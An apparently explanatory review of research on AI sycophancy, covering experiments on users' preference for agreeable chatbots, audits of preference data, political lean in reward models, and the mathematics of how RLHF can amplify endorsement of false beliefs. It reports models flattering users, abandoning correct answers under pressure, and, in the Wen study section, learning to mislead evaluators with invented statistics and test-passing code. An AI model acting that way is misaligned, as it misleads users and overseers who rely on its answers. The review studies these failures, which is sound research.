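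Opinions about policy can be just as stable. Nyhan and Reifler describe research in which John Sides and Jack Citrin corrected widespread misperceptions about the share of immigrants in the American population, with little effect on people's attitudes towards immigration. In other experiments, facts did change opinions. James Kuklinski and colleagues asked students how much of the national budget went on welfare and how much should. Some students were told the true figure straight after their guess, and their views on welfare policy changed. In a similar experiment, the researchers only supplied a set of relevant facts, and participants' views did not change.

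Voters are an imperfect comparison for raters. A voter may forgive one false claim because they like the politician for many other reasons, whereas a rater is supposed to judge one answer on its merits. But a rater influenced by political loyalty could accept that a politician misled the public and still prefer the answer that defends the politician.

### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Recent experiments with chatbots measure approval directly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The topics included gun control and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot that validated their views or to a disagreeable one that challenged them.

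Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and picked them when given the choice. Sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. The effect on attitudes came from a one-sided selection of facts, and the effect on enjoyment came from validation. A chatbot might therefore regain some approval by acknowledging the user's concerns while still including unwelcome facts, though the experiments dealt with political attitudes rather than claims that are plainly true or false.

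Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If a developer tells raters to mark down biased answers, raters who sincerely follow that instruction could penalise answers that correct them and favour answers that agree with them, believing that they are rewarding neutrality.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar preference in a more personal setting. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the person whose place they took to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict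 from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

People rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and 0.46 in the real ones. People also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that the critical chatbot had instructions to remain polite, so rudeness does not seem to explain the results.

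Participants who received the affirming replies also felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by more in the imagined disputes, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The replies people liked therefore strengthened their belief in a view that outsiders had rejected.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply. When they tried to write neutral replies, readers often interpreted them as quiet agreement. An evasive answer may therefore not be harmless. If a user says that climate change is a hoax and the model politely avoids addressing the claim, a rater who shares the belief may take the answer as support and reward it.

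### More sycophancy without more approval

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, how much money to share with a stranger, or how much tax an imaginary person owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their final choice either alone or after talking with one of two chatbots for about three minutes.

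The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT and was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a second version to help participants feel confident about their leaning, and its share was 77%.

Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, a marginally significant difference. All three differences are tiny, but they are evidence against a demand for more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann add that people may still like sycophancy in general, and that existing chatbots may already supply about as much of it as their users want.

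The advice also pulled people away from their first inclination. Among participants who decided alone, those who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the baseline chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, hardly any had predicted that the gap would narrow, and 82% had predicted that it would widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about as wide as without any chatbot.

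The likely reason is that even slanted advice contains information. After talking to the baseline chatbot, participants made smaller errors on questions that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, the advice narrowed the gap more among people who used AI tools at least once a week.

### Why the results differ

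The three sets of experiments conflict less than their headlines imply, mainly because they compared different things:

| Experiments | Subject | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Four political topics | Challenged the user's view | Validated it | The more agreeable one |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproved of the user's conduct | Affirmed it | The more agreeable one |
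| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, many of them about money | Favoured the user's leaning | Favoured it more strongly | The less agreeable one, by very little |

All three results would follow if approval rose steeply as a chatbot moved from opposing the user to mildly supporting them, and then levelled off. Rathje's and Cheng's teams would have measured the steep part of the curve, and Conlon and Schwardmann the flat part. A rater comparing a correcting answer with an endorsing one would be on the steep part, because one answer opposes their view and the other supports it. The finding that people do not want even more agreement from an already agreeable chatbot would therefore offer little reassurance about such comparisons.

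Different comparisons also explain most of the apparent conflict over beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared users of two chatbots. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their own two chatbots, the more sycophantic one left people closer to their initial view too. They also report that in the experiments by Rathje's team, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models set up to be especially agreeable or disagreeable sometimes shifted them.

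The topic may also matter, since many people care deeply about gun control or whether they treated a friend fairly, while few build their identity around a tax calculation or a savings decision. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects in areas tied to identity. In their 30 tasks, the effect of the advice on people's choices did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral decisions. But the moral decisions were mostly about sharing small sums or valuing public benefits, so they are a weak test of what happens when someone's politics are at stake.

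Another difference is that participants in many of the 30 tasks could earn money by deciding well, which gave them a reason to value helpful advice and resent flattery that cost them a bonus. Participants in Cheng's experiments lost nothing by enjoying a bad answer. Paid raters are more like Cheng's participants if they receive the same fee whichever answer they choose. Conlon and Schwardmann did not report whether opinions of the chatbots differed between paid and unpaid tasks, so we can only guess whether money matters.

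Differences in the questions researchers asked explain less. Both Cheng's team and Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to rate what they had read and whether they would use the chatbot again, and within each project the answers agreed with one another. Neither asked participants to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, as raters normally do. Seeing a flattering response next to a correction might make the flattery more obvious, but it might also make the correction feel harsher.

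So the comparison explains the most, though the topic could also contribute. Separating their effects would require varying the chatbot's agreeableness from open disagreement to heavy flattery on both political and neutral questions, which none of these three projects did.

### Chatbots that seem politically friendly or hostile

In the cases so far, the rater's politics have conflicted with the content of the answer. Raters may also have views about the model that wrote it. For example, many Republicans have heard prominent politicians describe AI systems as "woke".

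In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on the same language model. One had a left-leaning outlook and drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other had a right-leaning outlook and drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also cited independent fact-checkers where possible. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked half of them with each chatbot and rated them again.

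The chatbots' politics made little difference to what people believed. When a chatbot correctly identified a false headline, trust in the headline fell by 0.78 points on average, and a politically distant chatbot lowered trust as much as a politically close one. Correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust by 0.93 points. Political distance reduced that increase only when the headline also favoured the other side.

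In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use, and politics mattered much more than in the first. Of the liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Together, the two experiments give the clearest example of politics affecting people's preferences more than their beliefs. People would have learned roughly as much from either chatbot, but most preferred the one that matched their politics.

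The choice does not prove a partisan motive. Someone who honestly thinks Fox News is more reliable than The Guardian has a good reason to choose a chatbot that relies on Fox News, just as prior beliefs can explain some partisan judgements of evidence. Participants also chose before seeing any answers, so their choices reflected the quality they expected.

People also accepted the chatbots' wrong verdicts. When a chatbot mislabelled a true headline as false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points in the first experiment, about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. A rater who accepts corrections may therefore also give up a true belief after reading a confident but wrong answer, and then sincerely reward that answer.

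An explicit accusation of bias has a larger effect than a visible political leaning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed their belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and showed him with one of its politicians.

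Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% of people abandoned it. After the strong warning, which described the chatbot as an opponent's tool, agreement fell by 0.86 points and 22% abandoned the misconception. The warning made the drop in agreement 28% smaller, but the chatbot still changed many people's minds.

Participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. This resembles the counterarguing that Nyhan and Reifler proposed as the cause of backfire, except that it weakened the correction without reversing it. These participants also found ChatGPT less persuasive, were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted AI less in general. The warning reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the party line, so suspicion of the source seems to matter separately from whether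 people find a claim agreeable.

Suspicion of this kind might not distort preference data. Both answers in a pair usually come from the same model or closely related ones, so a rater who distrusts the model might mark both down equally. Suspicion would distort the data if the correction itself made the model look hostile. This is plausible because participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues perceived bias mainly in the chatbots that disagreed with them.

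### How a rater who accepts a correction may choose

A rater who has just accepted a correction may still vote against the answer that made it, for several reasons. They may have enjoyed the answer that endorsed their belief more. They may accept the facts but think the correcting answer was slanted or condescending. If the instructions ask for the most helpful answer, they may decide the user wanted support. They may also choose their side's answer to show loyalty, like survey respondents who give partisan answers they do not believe.

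Raters may also reward a correction because it taught them something. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tended to ask for the chatbot's help on tasks where they later rated the conversation as more useful, and they wanted help most on questions with a correct answer. Raters who look for the same kind of help on factual prompts could prefer an answer that shows them their mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices could matter. Suppose 100 raters share a false belief and the correcting answer changes the minds of 34. That matches the 34% who gave up their misconception in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment after a three-round conversation with no warning, though a single answer would probably persuade fewer people. If everyone votes for the answer they believe, the answer endorsing the false belief wins by 66 votes to 34, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward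 that is higher by ln(66/34), or about 0.66.

If seven of the 34 persuaded raters vote for the endorsing answer anyway, it wins by 73 to 27 and its advantage grows to about 0.99. The reward model would then learn a stronger preference for the falsehood than the raters' beliefs justify. If instead all 34 vote for the correction, and 20 of the unpersuaded raters join them because it is clearer or gives better sources, the correcting answer wins by 54 to 46, although most of the raters still think it is wrong.

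None of these experiments shows which pattern is more common, because none gave people with a newly corrected false belief a choice between the correction and an answer that endorsed the belief. Cheng's and Rathje's results make it likely that some raters would choose the endorsing answer. How many would do so probably depends on the subject, the tone of the correction and what raters are told to value.

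## What recorded preferences reward

Developers and researchers have published large collections of preference data, and many of the choices in them are between an answer that agrees with the user and one that does not. These records seldom include what the rater believed, but researchers can still compare the answers raters chose with those they rejected and work out which qualities made raters more likely to choose an answer.

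### Features that predict a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues did this with hh-rlhf, a public dataset of comparisons by Anthropic's crowd workers. They randomly sampled 15,000 pairs from the part where workers had picked the more helpful answer, and described each pair by 23 features. For each feature, they prompted GPT-4 with the conversation to label which answer was, for example, more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, or whether the two were about equal.

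A feature φ counts as +1 if answer A has more of the quality, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 for a tie. The analysis then estimates a weight α for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward split into named parts. The Bayesian method starts from the assumption that each weight is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then revises that assumption based on the raters' choices. It estimates all the weights together, so each one describes what a feature adds when the other features are equal. This matters because an answer that agrees with the user may also be friendlier or better written.

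The 23 feature weights correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the analysis had not used. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, did only slightly better, at about 72%.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. That is a reward difference of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time, and when they removed other features from the analysis, though in some of these runs an authoritative tone predicted choices better. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When an answer corrects a user's false belief, raters' preference for truth is therefore offset to some degree by their preference for agreement, and the answer's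 tone and clarity may determine whether they choose it.

The belief-matching feature covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 was asked which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and an answer can do this by suggesting a vegetarian recipe to a vegetarian. The label also does not depend on whether the user's belief was true. GPT-4 judged truthfulness without a reference answer, so it would have labeled a false answer truthful if it found the answer convincing.

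### A test with 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues ran a second test that dealt only with false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from an existing set of trick questions and a podcast on health myths, and the rest from GPT-4 with a human check. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. There were three kinds of answer:

- A bare correction, which was a single line such as "I don't think that's right."
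- An explained correction, which was a paragraph refuting the misconception.
- A sycophantic answer, which was a paragraph arguing that the misconception is true.

The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best one.

The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot released in 2023, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that the model rewards flattery, because the sycophantic answer was a developed argument and the bare correction was one line with no reasons. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison. The reward model usually scored them above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest group of misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45%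 of the time.

Crowd workers saw only the fairer comparison. Five of them judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgements. They were asked only to say which answer was better, without looking anything up. They mostly chose the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions' difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each one of being true. "Climate change is a hoax" and "vaccines are dangerous" are in the easiest group. The hardest group includes the claims that the sun looks yellow from space, that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States, and that every non-constant polynomial has a real root. The workers therefore did worst on the sort of claim that few people know or care much about. The ranking doesn't account for raters' own beliefs, although a rater who thinks climate change is a hoax would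 find that item the hardest of all.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the workers were also not the people who had voiced the misconceptions, and expected this to make the judgements more reliable. They did not record the workers' politics. The test measures whether people with no known stake in a claim can tell a good argument for the truth from a good argument for a falsehood, and they often can, but not always.

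### Persuaded and motivated raters

A persuaded rater picks a false answer because it makes a convincing case, while a motivated rater picks it because they want its conclusion to be true. Suppose a rater chooses a fluent answer that calls climate change a hoax over a clumsy correction. If someone rewrote both answers so that the correction was fluent and the hoax answer was clumsy, a persuaded rater would probably switch, but a strongly motivated rater would keep choosing the hoax answer and find a new reason for it.

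In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators more for correct judgements. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In another, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test a program written by a model.

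The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. They used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on careful human judgements of similar answers, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. For programming, the reward came from an automatic check that imitated the simple tests people tend to write.

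| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it raised evaluators' approval of their work by 6 to 14 percentage points. After training, the reading models invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. Unlike in the misconception test, nobody had told the models to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often.

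Motivated reasoning probably doesn't explain these errors. The evaluators had no obvious reason to want a particular answer about a passage they had just read, and they lost money when they were wrong. So a model can learn to get falsehoods approved even by raters who are trying to be accurate. A rise in approved falsehoods during training is therefore not by itself evidence of motivated reasoning.

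A rater can be both persuaded and motivated, because motivated reasoning makes a weak argument easier to accept. The distinction still affects what a developer should do. Hiring raters from several political camps could offset some motivated errors, but it would not help with an invented statistic that fools everyone equally.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement in an audit of preference data, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, published in October 2026. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The model also marked agreement as unwarranted when the answer should have challenged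 the claim and did not. On two sets of test items, it matched people's judgements about 92% of the time.

The audit covered the hh-rlhf dataset that Sharma's team had used, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which people from five countries choose among four answers. The table's first column of figures gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which the other answer did. The second column gives the share in which only the preferred answer agreed without warrant, minus the share in which only the other answer did. The last column, calculated from the audit's figures, gives how often raters preferred the answer that agreed without warrant when exactly one of the pair did.

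| Dataset | Gap for any agreement | Gap for unwarranted agreement | Unwarranted agreement preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 points | +2.3 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these numbers weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. Raters did prefer agreeable answers, but only modestly, and often when the user had a point.

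The gaps for unwarranted agreement are small partly because in 80% to 87% of pairs, either both answers agreed without warrant or neither did. When only one did, hh-rlhf raters preferred that answer 58% of the time, a mild bias equivalent to a reward difference of about 0.3. The rate for agreement of any kind was 59%, so there is little sign that these raters favored agreement less when the user was wrong. Community Alignment raters had no overall preference either way.

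Raters also disliked answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. On Chatbot Arena, when only one answer did this, voters preferred the other about 74% of the time. That preference was correct, but a reward model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones might learn from it to avoid contradicting anyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly worry that datasets with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

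The gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was much larger than average for some kinds of prompt. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or another person, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, but 3.4 points in hh-rlhf and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The gap also depended on how open the user seemed to disagreement. For contested claims on Chatbot Arena, it was 18.8 points when the user sounded defensive or certain and 6.0 points when the user gave mixed signals. When a user with an invalid claim invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

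The Chatbot Arena results are what one would expect from motivated rating. Voters there wrote their own prompts, so the person who sounds unwilling to hear disagreement also judges the answers. But prior beliefs could also explain these choices, as they did for Ann and Bob. The audit did not compare voters by their politics, so it cannot show whether political identity influenced their choices.

The raters alone also cannot explain the differences between the datasets, because the prompts and answers differed too. The hh-rlhf workers were paid to act as users, Chatbot Arena voters asked their own questions, and Community Alignment was designed to capture a range of values. The gap also varied within Community Alignment, although its average was near zero. Among its American raters, the gap for invalid factual claims was 10.1 points in favour of agreement, though this rests on only 375 pairs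 from about 125 choices. For contested claims about the user's character or abilities, the gap in the same group was 14.2 points against agreement.

### Sycophancy from other sources

An earlier audit, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), found no general reward for sycophancy in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, another widely used dataset, which developers use to train public reward models. In 2.7% of pairs only the chosen answer was sycophantic, and in 3.0% only the rejected one was. Neither answer was sycophantic in 91.4% of pairs, so reward models had few examples from which to learn to favor or avoid sycophancy.

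Bharadwaj and colleagues also wrote 100 questions that convey an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in how much they flattered and agreed with the user. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Those models are no longer current, but the result suggests that developers may not avoid human bias by using AI judges.

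The reward models trained on Skywork data chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 40% of pairs. A reward model can therefore match its raters' overall rate of sycophancy while rewarding sycophantic answers in different cases than they would.

Much of a model's sycophancy may also predate preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The three benchmarks covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and flattering a user's self-image. After fine-tuning on example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons,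 by 4.2 points on average.

Preference training increased sycophancy in some cases. The largest increase, from 84.8% to 92.0%, was in how often Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. They added that training would have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but training did not remove it. If raters neither reward nor punish sycophancy much, a model can keep the sycophancy it learned earlier.

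The answers that raters compare can also pass on sycophancy from the model that generated them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on neutral preference data can make a model more likely to give in to a user, depending on which model generated the data. It measured how often an assistant abandoned a correct factual answer when the user objected. In such a case, removing every biased choice from the data would not remove the cause of the sycophancy.

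### Political lean in reward models

If raters favour answers that suit their politics, a reward model trained on their preferences might favour one political side, and some do. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preference datasets. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with each pair on the same topic and in a similar style. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

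Left-leaning raters may not explain why reward models favor left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues then trained 12 reward models on true and false statements or answers, with no human preferences involved. They trained one for each combination of three language model sizes and four datasets, which covered school science, facts about people and places from Wikipedia, questions that invite common errors, and very obvious facts. Eleven of the 12 also scored left-leaning statements higher, and the lean usually grew with model size.

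Political material in the datasets does not seem to explain this. The researchers found that it made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. To check whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share a style, such as more frequent use of "not", they also trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for the dataset of obvious facts but not for the other three. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that models may learn from their original training text which positions go with which political camp. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) refers to the same stage of training in its title.

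A left-leaning reward model is therefore weak evidence of motivated raters, because a similar lean can appear without any raters. Raters could still have caused part of the lean in the three public models, but this experiment cannot separate their influence from other causes.

The lean is not evidence of untruthfulness either. Many political statements express values, and a reward model that prefers a higher minimum wage to a lower one has not made a factual mistake. When statements make factual claims, one side's may be more accurate on a given topic. Both groups of reward models leaned left on climate and energy and right on taxation. On climate and energy, a preference for statements that accept the science of global warming would count as a left-leaning bias in this test. Testing whether a reward model favours falsehoods would require statements known to be true or false, including some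 where the truth is awkward for the left and some where it is awkward for the right.

Motivated raters can also produce a reward model with no political lean. If half the raters are liberal and half conservative, and each writes prompts expressing their own views and always picks the answer that agrees with them, then liberal and conservative answers win equally often. A test like Fulay's, which scores political statements without a user's opinion attached, could then show perfect balance. But the reward model's input includes the prompt as well as the answer, and in every pair the winning answer agrees with the person who wrote the prompt.

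## How training enlarges a bias in the ratings

A reward model's bias toward agreement affects users only when a developer trains a chatbot on the reward model's scores. The chatbot can then endorse a falsehood far more often than the raters chose it. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how the ratings affect whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic.

### The formula for the trained model

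Training balances the reward against the penalty for departing from the starting model. For each prompt, the goal is the set of answer probabilities that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically. β is again the optimisation pressure. Many other papers use β for the weight of the penalty, so in those papers a large β means weak pressure.

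The problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and r(y) is the answer's reward. Training multiplies each starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z, the average weight, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user says that climate change is a hoax, and the starting model endorses the claim in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Suppose also that every endorsing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The odds of endorsement start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β). At β = 1 they become 0.25 × 1.65 ≈ 0.41, which is a share of 29%. The table shows what happens at higher pressure and from other starting points:

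| Endorsing share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 20% | 29% | 75% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 92% | 99% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward advantage of 0.5 means raters choose the endorsing answer about 62% of the time. A model that gives the endorsing answer half the time before training, and is trained at β = 1, ends up giving it about 62% of the time as well. Stronger optimization pressure raises that share further, until the model almost always gives an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

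These values of β do not correspond to the settings of any real chatbot. The result depends on β multiplied by the reward advantage, and reward models score answers on different scales.

### When endorsement rises

In practice, endorsing answers do not all have the same reward, and neither do correcting ones. To allow for this, let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A is then the share of endorsing answers. After training, this share is the average of A × e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the original share gives:

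change in endorsement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance of two quantities, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, endorsement rises exactly when the starting model's endorsing answers have higher weights on average than its correcting ones. The truth of an answer affects the outcome only through its reward.

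With just two kinds of answer, the equation becomes:

change in endorsement = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the share of endorsing answers before training, M₁ is their average weight, and M₀ is the average weight of correcting answers. In the example at β = 1, the endorsing share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.13 ≈ 0.09, from 20% to 29%.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so endorsement rises if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls if they have a lower one. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

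Under stronger pressure, the kind of answer with the higher average reward can become less common, because the exponential weight favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, have a reward of 3. Corrections then average only 0.15, so weak training favours endorsement. From a start of 20%, endorsement rises to 26% at β = 1 but drops to 8% at β = 2, because the few excellent corrections then receive most of the weight. Similarly, a few very persuasive endorsements can win even when corrections score better on average.

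These results apply to individual prompts. A model's overall sycophancy is an average over many prompts that convey false beliefs, so it can fall even if training makes the model endorse some of those beliefs more often.

### Why a majority of raters is not enough

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices, and Shapira and colleagues show which feature of those choices determines it. Take every pair of one endorsing and one correcting answer to a prompt, and let P be the share of raters who would prefer the endorsing one. Their statistic is:

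B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

Comparisons between two endorsing answers, or between two corrections, do not count because they cannot raise one group's reward relative to the other's. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, B equals the mean reward gap, so a positive B means that weak training increases endorsement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that B is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

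B can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is an abusive rant that wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win about 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the polite answers and −4.60 for the rants, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, which means the reward favours correction on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity.

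This offers little protection in practice. As training proceeds, the rants nearly disappear and the polite endorsements become more common. In this example, endorsement falls only when β is below about 0.1. At β = 1 it rises from 20% to 25%, although the average reward still favours correction. A developer who checks only the average reward could therefore miss the increase.

Raters' preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In one case that Shapira and colleagues constructed, raters prefer an endorsing answer to one correction, that correction to a second, and the second to the endorsing answer. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. The fitted rewards slightly favour correction, with a gap of −0.07, even though B is 0.32.

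A large enough B still guarantees a positive gap. For example, if the true and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a B above about 0.22 is enough, which means raters favour endorsement by slightly more than 55 to 45 in each pair. A weaker bias might or might not produce a gap.

### Models that rarely endorse the falsehood

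The factor p × (1 − p) in the equation for two kinds of answer is largest when the starting model gives both kinds equally often, and shrinks towards zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training should barely change a model that is confident of the truth whatever the user believes. In the table above, a model that endorses the claim in 0.1% of its answers before training endorses it in only 1.2% at β = 5.

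Strong enough pressure overcomes this, as the 13% at β = 10 shows. Training under this formula can make a rare answer common, but it cannot produce an answer that the starting model never gives.

The relevant starting share is also specific to the prompt the user sends. A model may always say that the planet is warming when asked neutrally, yet sometimes agree with a user who insists that it is not. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Even models with only pretraining shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt claimed it was right, and they shifted further when the prompt attributed the claim to a professor rather than an unreliable source.

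A model's confidence in its answer did little to stop it from changing that answer when a user objected. Pretrained models mostly kept their answer if the user only expressed doubt, but every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. If the user named an alternative, most of the models with later training gave up strongly favoured answers about as often as weakly favoured ones. This does not refute the formula, because some of the later training used example answers rather than a reward. But a model's knowledge of the right answer, measured on a neutral question, is a poor guide to whether it will keep that answer when a user objects.

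### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour endorsement. They used general-knowledge questions that Sharma's team had adapted to include a user's mistake. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

The researchers had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt, telling it to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which were all trained on human comparisons and ranged from 0.4 billion to about seven billion parameters.

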